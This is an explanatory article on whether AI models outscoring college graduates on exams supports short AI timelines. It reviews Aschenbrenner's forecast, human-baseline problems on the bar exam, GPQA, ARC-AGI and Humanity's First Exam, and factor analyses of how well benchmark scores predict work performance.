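# Do AI exam results that beat college graduates support short AI timelines?

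## What was forecast, and what would count as evidence for it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters have long based timelines on the growth of computing power and the opinions of researchers, and more recently on exam results as well. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text, and their developers then train them further to answer questions, reason in steps and use software. By December 2026 the best of these models beat college graduates on almost every exam. Some people conclude that AI will soon do most of what graduates do for a living. Others reply that an exam mark is very weak evidence of ability to do a job, at least when a machine takes the exam.

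A *short timeline* here means a forecast that AI will do most of a skilled graduate's cognitive work by about the end of 2028.

### The forecast of June 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI until April 2024, gave the best-known version of such a forecast in his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), warned that he was by then an AI investor and so had a stake in the matter. It also said he was in a minority, since most experts at the time did not expect human-level AI to come from language models.

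In the PDF that Aschenbrenner updated on June 6, 2024, the introduction reads, "By 2025/26, these machines will outpace college graduates." The introduction on the essay's website has "many college graduates" instead. The newsletter AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) quoted the website version, as The Free Press did later. The word "many" makes the forecast easier to fulfill, because an AI that beats only the weaker half of a graduating class has outpaced many graduates, though hardly graduates in general.

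Aschenbrenner's prediction, with or without "many", did not specify the tasks at which AI would outpace graduates, the conditions, or who would judge, so later readers have had to fill the gap. The *Retrospective Book Review* counted the prediction as plainly true of homework and exams but ambiguous beyond them, because Aschenbrenner had meant more than that. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) adds the words "across knowledge work" to the prediction and grades it by benchmarks of professional tasks and coding. Its stated rule is to interpret an ambiguous claim as a careful reader would have in 2024. That rule is fair, but it means that the choice of interpretation determines which evidence counts before anyone looks at the evidence.

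Aschenbrenner reached his dates by extending a trend in AI capability, which he described in terms of levels of schooling. He compared GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to a preschooler because it could string together a few plausible sentences and could barely count to five. He compared GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary-school pupil. He compared GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-schooler because it could write fairly sophisticated code, reason through difficult competition mathematics and outscore the great majority of high-school students on tests such as the SAT. He admitted that comparing AI with human intelligence in this way is "difficult and flawed", but thought it was still informative.

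Aschenbrenner attributed the climb to growth in *effective compute*, which is the amount of computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, effective compute has grown tenfold. He measured this growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or powers of ten, so a threefold gain is about half an OOM. Training GPT-4 took roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw computation as training GPT-2, which is 3.5 to 4 OOMs. Better algorithms added another 1 to 2, for a total of 4.5 to 6. He expected 3 to 6 more over the four years to the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, a factor of 100,000. He reasoned that if the earlier increase had taken AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler, a similar increase should take it past college graduates to the level of PhDs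 and experts.

The arithmetic assumes somewhat faster progress than the existing trend. Computation and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing by about half an OOM a year, which adds up to 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000, over four years. Reaching 5 requires either the larger training clusters that Aschenbrenner called plausible, rather than the ones he called very likely, or faster algorithmic progress than his best guess. A bigger weakness is the step from OOMs to school years, which rests entirely on the analogy because no formula converts one into the other.

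He added another kind of gain, which he found hardest to quantify. He called models in 2024 "hobbled" because they had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer and mostly answered without thinking first. Removing such handicaps, or "unhobbling", could make the same model much more useful. On a set of multi-step tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, GPT-4's success rate rose from 5% to nearly 40% through better training after the initial stage, tools and supporting software, with the same base model. Aschenbrenner expected unhobbling to turn chatbots into *agents*, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

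Aschenbrenner gave dates for other milestones besides beating college graduates. He forecast that AI would "outcompete PhDs in raw problem-solving smarts" by "2025/2026 or so", and that "drop-in remote workers" would start to automate software engineering and other cognitive jobs on a wide scale by 2027/28. Such an agent would join a company like a new employee, message its colleagues, and work on its own for weeks to complete a project. He also found it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which was how he defined artificial general intelligence (AGI).

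He attached large error bars to all this. Developers might run out of text to train on, or unhobbling might stall and leave the world with "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". If unhobbling stalled, AI could beat graduates on every exam while graduates kept their jobs, so his account allows for exam success without a short timeline. He also put little weight on future test scores. He expected models to saturate every benchmark of 2024, but said in a footnote that this was "not saying much", since it mostly reflected how hard it is to write a difficult enough test.

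### Four endpoints, and why their dates differ

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, by which researchers compare AI models. A bar exam becomes one as soon as somebody puts several models through it and marks them all in the same way. Beating graduates on benchmarks of this kind is one of four endpoints that people run together when they argue about Aschenbrenner's sentence:

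1. AI scores higher than graduates on exams.
2. AI does single pieces of professional work, such as a legal memo or a spreadsheet model, as well as graduates do.
3. AI does whole graduate jobs, month after month, with nobody filling the gaps.
4. AI replaces the researchers who develop AI.

An exam question usually includes everything the candidate needs and has an answer the examiner already knows. Work includes both *verifiable tasks*, whose results somebody can check quickly and objectively, such as code with tests or a formal proof, and *judgement tasks*, such as choosing a research direction, which have no quick objective check. Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) explains why AI might improve faster at verifiable tasks. When a result is easy to check, AI companies can train models on the task directly, and the model can repeatedly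 test and repair its own output as it works. In his trials in early 2026, agents completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on large software projects. On small research projects, poor taste and judgement were the biggest obstacle, and he thought judgement was improving substantially more slowly than general skill as an agent. These are one researcher's trials with models that their makers have since replaced, but his explanation gives a reason to expect exam scores to improve faster than performance on at least some kinds of work.

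Someone who can do each task in a job may still be of little use until they have the context. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee five minutes after arrival, who has not read the company's documents or talked to the team. He thought that very long inputs could solve this "onboarding problem". If he was wrong, good results on single tasks, each with its context supplied, would overstate how close AI is to doing the whole job.

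Replacing AI researchers need not come last of the four, though it looks the most distant. Aschenbrenner argued that their job is unusually exposed because it takes place entirely on computers and is the job that people at AI companies know best how to train a model for. Regulation could also slow the use of AI in medicine and law long after AI is able to do the work. On this view, AI might take over AI research before most other graduate jobs, and the automated researchers would then remove the remaining obstacles. Someone who doubts that AI will acquire judgement so quickly would expect it to take over most other graduate jobs first.

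Forecast dates depend heavily on the endpoint chosen. A Lawfare critique of the essay cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of automating complex knowledge work, such as AI research, by 2060, but did not reach 50% for full automation of labour until the 2100s. Those dates now look very late, and the critique noted concerns that the respondents were not typical of the field. The gap of decades between the two answers still matters, because Aschenbrenner thought the first kind of automation would lead to the second within a few years.

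Forecasts differ even among people who expect fast progress. Ajeya Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that, for someone whose timeline is only a few years long, changing the definition of the milestone can double or triple the median forecast. She separates three stages in the automation of any sector. At *adequacy*, machines can just about keep producing without people. At *parity*, removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people would. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left. Her median date for parity was early 2030 in AI research and mid-2032 in the whole chain of chips, factories and power plants behind AI. Greenblatt's medians for similar milestones, as of spring 2026, were early 2031 and late 2034. He gave a 30% chance to parity in AI research by the end of 2028, and perhaps 26% to the similar but stricter condition that firing every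 human would slow progress by only about 5%.

### From an exam mark to a date

Getting from exam results to a short timeline takes four inferences: from exam score to ability, from ability to work tasks, from work tasks to whole jobs, and from the present trend to a future date. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) explain how to test such inferences, borrowing from the theory of psychological and educational testing. A score M supports a conclusion I only when combined with some assumptions A (M ∧ A → I). Their procedure is to state the conclusion exactly, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against each, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

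**From exam score to ability.** An exam score predicts how a model will do on more questions of the same kind if the exam questions played no part in building the model, are a random sample of their kind, and are numerous. Aschenbrenner thought that the leading companies met the first condition, and pointed to an analysis by the data company Scale AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious and warns that memorised answers can inflate scores. Ability also means more than answering further questions of the same kind. People who do well on a law exam can usually do other legal tasks, and examiners rely on that. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that AI models do not behave as theories of human testing assume, since small, innocuous changes to a question can markedly alter their performance. High scores indicate ability if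 the models that earn them also do well on new questions, in unfamiliar formats and on other problems that call for the same ability, but not if their scores collapse when someone rewrites the questions.

Testing the inference from ability to work tasks requires comparing what AI and experienced professionals produce on real work. The inference is sound if the models with the best exam scores also do best in these comparisons, and gains in one go with gains in the other. It fails if scores keep rising while the work stays unusable. Usability is a stricter standard than correctness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which an agent wrote code that functioned, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could accept it.

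**From work tasks to whole jobs.** Cotra's way of defining milestones suggests testing how far output would fall if the people were removed. She notes that the fall has always been 100% in every major sector of the economy. This link would be confirmed if employers gave an agent a complete role for months and the results held up without a person quietly correcting them. It would be disproved if AI did more and more of the separate tasks but still needed people at least as much to supply context, check results and decide what to do next.

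A trend in exam scores can't be used to forecast dates once the scores approach 100%, so the forecast needs a trend in something closer to work. Evidence for extending such a trend to a future date would be earlier forecasts that were made this way and came true. The forecast would fail if the trend slowed before it reached the endpoint, or if the abilities AI still lacked were improving more slowly than those the trend measures. Aschenbrenner himself expected the growth of effective compute to slow after the early 2030s, because spending cannot keep multiplying indefinitely, and wrote that AGI might be "a long way out" if the present expansion did not produce it. The forecast date could also be too late, since AI that speeds up AI research would bring AGI sooner.

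Someone who gives each of the four links an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 41%. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that the evidence can be sufficient for each of two inferences but not for the two combined. Suppose that a bare language model does well on a law exam, and that a law firm finds its lawyers work well with an AI research tool. The firm has tested a different system, with a search engine attached and lawyers correcting the output, so the exam result may not help explain the firm's result. In a real case Reynolds gives, companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented material) based on how they had built them, but an independent evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

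The law firm's result does not depend on the exam, however, because a direct study of work can replace the inference from test scores. Someone who thinks exams are worthless as evidence could still hold a short timeline because of what AI does in offices and laboratories. AI might also fail at whole jobs for years even if its exam scores reflected a real and general ability.

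## Compare AI with graduates on the same exam

The claim that AI beats graduates on an exam depends on two scores, and the human score is often the less reliable one. A *human baseline* is the score of a specified group of people on the same tasks under specified conditions, and many benchmarks have none. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of how people answer questions about images, audited 101 vision benchmarks. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and only one of those stated how much time people had.

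### What makes a comparison fair

A percentile is a rank within a particular group, so the same mark can look excellent among people resitting an exam and mediocre among those who passed it. Human scores also depend on time, tools and motivation. People paid a small fee to solve puzzles have less reason to check their answers than law graduates whose careers depend on the result. An AI model's score depends on how long it may reason, whether it can search the web or run code, how the examiner words the request, and whether one attempt counts or the best of several. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological knowledge, recommends that developers state how many people took the human version and how it differed from the AI's.

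The exam questions may also have been in the model's training data, which researchers call *contamination*. Memorised answers to particular questions could raise the model's score but would be no use in a law office. Broad legal knowledge from training in effect lets the model take a closed-book exam with the book open, but it would give the model the same advantage in a law office.

The choice of questions can also bias a comparison. Keeping only questions that people can solve raises human scores, while keeping only those that some AI model gets wrong lowers AI scores. Several of the best-known benchmarks filter questions in one of these ways, and Humanity's First Exam uses both.

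### GPT-4 and the bar exam

*GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported in December 2022 that GPT-3.5 trailed human test-takers by about 17% on the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the whole Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use to license lawyers. OpenAI estimated that this score was at about the 90th percentile, while GPT-3.5's was at about the 10th.

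Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, examined which test-takers GPT-4 had outscored. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its 90th-percentile figure. The figure matches a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time takers.

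Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups. For people who took the exam in July, he used a chart from Illinois. For first-time takers, he assumed that scores follow a normal distribution. He took the mean from official data (143.8 on each half of the exam, or 287.6 in total) and calculated the spread of total scores from New York's pass rate. To estimate GPT-4's rank among people who passed, he removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark.

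| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(The last row gives the 45th percentile for the whole exam, but his abstract gives the 48th.) Compared with people qualified to practise, GPT-4 scored slightly below the median overall and near the bottom on the essays, which resemble a lawyer's work more than the multiple-choice questions do.

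Even GPT-4's essay percentiles may be too high. The researchers who gave it the exam reported no formal marking rubric. They compared its essays with sample good answers from Maryland that had no published marks. They were lawyers but not trained bar examiners, and at first they did not mark blind. The multiple-choice result was more reliable. When Martínez repeated that part, GPT-4 got 75.6% correct, against 75.7% originally. He also found that the score depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question, and 79.5% with worked examples and fuller instructions. Those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time takers.

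It is still unclear whether GPT-4 saw bar exam questions during training. *Caveat Lector* (2024) argued that one has to assume it had seen past questions and their answers, because OpenAI's documentation described leak checks for traditional benchmarks but not for the bar exam. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) noted that outsiders cannot verify the claim that no questions leaked.

GPT-4 made a similar jump in medicine. On a 2021 exam for American plastic surgery residents (doctors in specialist training), GPT-3.5 ranked at the 3rd percentile and GPT-4 at the 97th, according to *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023). The exam monitors training rather than licensing doctors, but the comparison group was at least the right one, all 1,255 residents.

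These results predate the models of late 2026, which are far stronger than GPT-4 and would almost certainly pass the bar exam that it passed. It is reasonable to infer that they would also pass the written licensing exams in medicine and accounting. But GPT-4's 90th percentile is not a valid minimum for its successors, because GPT-4 never ranked that high against a fair sample of graduates.

### GPQA, where the experts also make mistakes

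GPQA tests scientific knowledge and reasoning at doctoral level. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with a PhD in the relevant field, or working towards one, got 65% right, or 74% when questions the experts later recognised as flawed are excluded. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and spent over half an hour on average.

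AI companies usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the benchmark came out, and guessing would give 25%. The leading models now score above the experts' 74%.

A model's Diamond score isn't directly comparable with the experts' 65% or 74%, because those figures come from a different set of questions. A question got into Diamond only if both expert checkers answered it correctly and most of the non-experts answered it wrongly. The checkers' score on Diamond is therefore perfect by construction and doesn't show how a third expert would do, while the non-experts score lower than they would on a random set of science questions. GPQA is good evidence that AI knows more science than a graduate does outside their own subject, but weaker evidence about how far AI is ahead of a specialist.

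### ARC-AGI, where knowledge should not help

The ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to require almost no knowledge. In the puzzles in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes, and place each one in the hole of the same shape.

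The benchmark's makers tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, who were paid $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each correct solution. Each puzzle in the final benchmark was solved by at least two people, so the makers call it 100% solvable by humans. The average person does not score 100%, since only 75% of attempts succeeded. Occupation, mathematical background and experience with puzzles made no clear difference to performance.

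OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the puzzles in May 2025, which Chollet and colleagues regarded as noise. By December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, 37.6%, of the commercial models verified by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles. GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November 2026.

Some of this rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its next benchmark, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the colours that ARC puzzles assign to numbers, although its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The foundation concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. It also believes that models have been able to train on huge numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not. Such training would teach them this type of puzzle without necessarily making them better at unfamiliar problems.

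ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 simple turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The foundation published 25 of the games and made the private ones different and harder. A player who completes a level scores (h/a)², where a is the number of actions taken and h is the human baseline. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the reward for beating the baseline.

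The value of h is the median number of actions among people who *completed* that level, so those who gave up have no effect on it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 human attempts at the 25 public games, 145 of which (42%) completed every level. In one game, only 2 of 14 players finished. In *momom2's shortform* on the forum LessWrong, momom2 complained that this scoring guarantees humans a high mark and was "basically p-hacking". The complaint is fair about the label "100%", because a typical member of the public would score well below that, but it does not explain away the early gap between people and AI. No leading model scored above 0.5% at launch, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% and 0.18% for the next pair, whereas many people who failed to finish a game still completed several levels.

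The gap closed within months, though the size of the jump depends on the software around the model (the harness). In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes after each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories instead of losing them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, replied that general settings open to every customer were fair but software made for the benchmark was not. ARC Prize now tests models both in its standard set-up and with such general settings.

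| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the later figures come from ARC Prize's leaderboard. The 70.3% is ARC Prize's own figure, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard set-up, so GPT-6.2 does not lead on both.

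Scores on the same set-up rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, a very large gain for two months. The 99.9% score in September came from the other set-up, so it shouldn't be compared with the 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that OpenAI had relied on the higher of GPT-6 Astra's two scores. The standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies, because it gives them all the same minimal interface. The adapted set-up seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because human players did not forget their reasoning between moves.

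On the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or some $340 a game, while a human attempt cost about $13 before bonuses. ARC Prize does not call the result artificial general intelligence, because the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and a definite way to win.

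### Humanity's First Exam, where the questions are easy

An AI that beats people on hard questions may still be unreliable on easy ones. Unlike most benchmarks, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that people find simple. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

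An original question was included only if at least one of five AI models got it wrong in at least one of four tries and at least three of four people solved it. Both requirements favour people. Even so, the top five models got between 95.6% and 97.8% right on a single try, while people got 90.8% of the original questions right. The people had only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and most of their errors were slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.

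The models do less well when they have to be right every time. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each question right and its errors are independent, it has about an 86% chance (0.97⁵) of getting five in a row right. Even a small error rate becomes a serious problem over a long series of steps.

Kelly and colleagues used a stricter definition of consistency than five in a row. A model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in all. The top five models averaged 85.8% by this measure, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The match with the 86% above is a coincidence. Independent errors at a rate of 3% would have given 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The models did much better because they fail some questions repeatedly and almost never fail others. Across all 18 models studied, about half of the shortfall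 came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

No human figure is comparable to the 85.8%, because nobody asked the same person to answer a whole family of questions four times. As the closest comparison, all four people solved the same 86 of the 136 original questions (63%), while each of the top five models got at least 93.8% of questions right on all four tries. The human figure comes from four different people rather than one person trying four times, so it doesn't show that people are less consistent than the models, but it does make it risky to assume that they are more consistent.

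About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often from misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. (An AI model sorted the errors by cause, and a second model's count was 72%.) With extra reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Answering the familiar version of a question accounted for 8% of errors, for example when a model gave the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition the examiner had changed.

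People found the vision questions easiest. Across question types, human and AI accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cites an earlier study of 316 people on the first ARC puzzles, which found no correlation between what was hard for them and what was hard for AI. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the pattern of errors in their study is more informative than the error rates, which are a poor guide to how often AI fails on everyday questions.

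### How far ahead, and of whom

Only the comparisons on the bar exam, the surgery exam and GPQA used people with known professional or academic training. ARC Prize tested the general public, and Kelly and colleagues did not select people for expertise. The best model scores about 21 percentage points above the average person's 75% on ARC-AGI-2. Occupation and mathematical background made no clear difference on that test, so graduates would probably not close the gap. On the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam, AI leads by 5 to 7 points for a single try, despite two filters that favoured the humans.

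AI outscores typical graduates on tests of knowledge and abstract reasoning, though its margin over specialists in their own field is less certain. Its remaining errors make the scores harder to rely on. A manager checking a new graduate's work looks hardest at the difficult parts, but AI may make mistakes in easy ones, such as counting mugs.

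## Check whether exam scores predict work scores

Employers take a good mark on a bar exam as a sign that the candidate could learn skills the exam doesn't test, such as calming an angry client or noticing that a contract has a page missing. They have some reason to, because humans who do well on one test of thinking tend to do well on others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904. He explained the pattern by a *general factor*, the single statistical dimension that best accounts for the correlations among many test scores. Examiners also don't bother to test abilities that nearly every adult has, such as remembering what a colleague said yesterday.

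None of this can be taken for granted with a language model. Law students prepare for the bar exam for a limited time and have spent the rest of their lives learning other things. An AI company can train a model on more exam-like material than any student could read, which may raise its marks without improving the skills that usually accompany such marks in people. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives a small example from the AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score would therefore not predict how well a model handles large numbers. This gap hardly matters for human candidates, because someone who can solve AIME problems can also multiply large numbers, given paper and enough time.

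On the other hand, training on a huge range of text might give a model abilities that are correlated much as a person's are. Its exam marks would then help predict its work performance for the same reason that a graduate's do. To find out which possibility is closer to the truth, researchers have to compare many models on many tests.

### What benchmarks measure

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, all from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity. A benchmark without such evidence may still be valid, but anyone who treats its score as a measure of "reasoning" is relying on its name. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare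 results. About 38% of the benchmarks took material from human exams or other existing sources, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes two standard checks. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate (*convergent validity*), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). If a model's rank on one mathematics benchmark barely predicts its rank on another, at least one of the benchmarks is measuring something else. If mathematics scores correlate just as strongly with history scores, the benchmarks may be measuring something broader than mathematics.

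In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran both checks on 53 models and 56 benchmarks, later excluding eight benchmarks as saturated or unreliable. They ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings. The rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched those on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they matched those on other reasoning benchmarks, so the two labels did not correspond to separate abilities.

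The test's format also mattered. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests), a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. The sharpest divide was between benchmarks with free-form answers marked by another AI model and all the others. Real work mostly calls for free-form answers, so multiple-choice exams differ from it in format as well as content. Desai and colleagues did not first remove the general factor, which might explain why reasoning and knowledge looked alike. They also left out tasks that take more than one exchange, and therefore most of what an agent does.

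### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is the usual way to look for a general factor. For AI models it goes roughly as follows:

1. Put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns so that all have the same average and spread.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.
3. Look for one hidden number per model that would produce these correlations. Each benchmark has a *loading*, which is its correlation with the hidden number. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 that share nothing else should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
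4. Subtract the correlations that this factor explains and look for a pattern in the remainder. If the law and accounting benchmarks still go together, they may share a second factor.
5. Stop when another factor would explain no more than a factor found in random numbers.

The result summarizes correlations and does not show what causes them. Two benchmarks can load on the same factor because they require the same skill, or because AI companies happen to improve two different skills at the same time.

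### Twelve benchmarks on one leaderboard

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used this method to test whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything that exams do not. The data came from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, as of July 6, 2026, and covered twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations (each is one model at one setting for how much it reasons). Four of the benchmarks were "economic": GDPval, a set of tasks from professional jobs; Terminal-Bench v2.1, in which an agent uses a computer's command line; τ³-Banking, which simulates requests to a bank; and τ²-Bench, which tests the use of software tools in customer service. The other eight included GPQA Diamond and tests of physics, scientific coding and following instructions.

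Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance. Zhu's stopping rule, chosen beforehand, kept only this factor, so the economic benchmarks had no separate factor. On this evidence, the models that do best on exams are largely the ones that do best on simulated work, much as with people.

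A second test complicated the result. Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the other scores accounted for about 77% of the differences between models, and three factors did slightly better, at 81%. Three factors also beat the average with the best-fitting linear methods, but did worse with methods based on decision trees. They improved predictions for the non-economic benchmarks as a group too, so the extra information is not specific to work. Some predictions were far off. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick did worse on GDPval than their other scores suggested, and a version of Grok 4.3 with reasoning turned off did much better.

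The three-factor solution also hints at a difference between exams and work. After Zhu removed the effect of release date, GDPval loaded 0.84 on one factor and GPQA Diamond loaded 0.01. On another factor, GPQA Diamond loaded 0.95 and GDPval loaded 0.13. The stopping rule did not justify extracting these factors, and both correlate with a third factor at about 0.7, so the separation is only a hypothesis to test on new data.

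Zhu's main results come from only 96 of the 421 configurations, those with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The 77% is also less useful for reasoning from exams than it looks, because Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven, three of which were also economic. Zhu did not test how well academic scores alone predict work scores, which would have required hiding all four economic benchmarks at once. The data also includes nothing from outside the leaderboard, such as whether a client accepted the work.

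Even a perfect correlation between exam scores and work scores would not show that AI can do the work. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on an exam, and complete 5%, 10% and 15% of the tasks in a job. The correlation is 1, yet the best model fails 85% of the tasks. Employers know from experience roughly how well people with a given exam mark work. They can't infer this for AI from a correlation across models, so a model that matches a graduate's exam mark may work far below or far above a graduate's standard.

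### How the calendar inflates a correlation

Newer AI models tend to score higher on everything, so exam scores and work scores can correlate simply because both rise with release date. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and know more words, and the correlation mostly disappears among children of the same age. Among AI models, release date alone accounted for about half of the variation on Zhu's first factor (R² = 0.505).

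A *partial correlation* estimates how closely two things would go together if a third were held constant. Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 and that each has a squared correlation of 0.505 with release date. Each then correlates with the date at about 0.71. Even if they had nothing else in common, the date alone would make them correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.505. Removing that part, and rescaling for the variation left in each benchmark, gives

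(0.79 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.58.

Their shared variance (the square of the correlation) falls from 62% to 33%. This example is only illustrative, because the 0.79 is an average over all pairs of benchmarks and the 0.505 describes the first factor rather than any single benchmark.

Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark and repeated the factor analysis. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the size of the fall is very uncertain, and the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24 points. Kearns had earlier similarly adjusted for model size on another leaderboard, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Benchmarks still agree a good deal after either adjustment, so the general factor probably reflects more than models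 improving over time.

Whether to remove the trend depends on the question. A company choosing between two models released in the same month should remove it, to learn whether the model with better exam results will also work better. For a forecaster predicting how well next year's models will work, the trend is real progress. But if exam scores and work scores rise together mainly because AI companies work on both, the exam adds little to the forecast. The forecaster would need to extend the trend in work scores directly, because the companies might improve exam scores and work scores at different rates.

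### Tests written for particular occupations

If a general exam leaves something out, an exam about the job might predict work better. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, wrote tests for 43 of the 44 occupations in GDPval. They had a language model play a worker in each occupation and turned its answers into 50 requests that such a worker might make. A second language model judged each response against a reference model's. These tests resemble exams more than jobs, because each request includes all the information needed to answer it.

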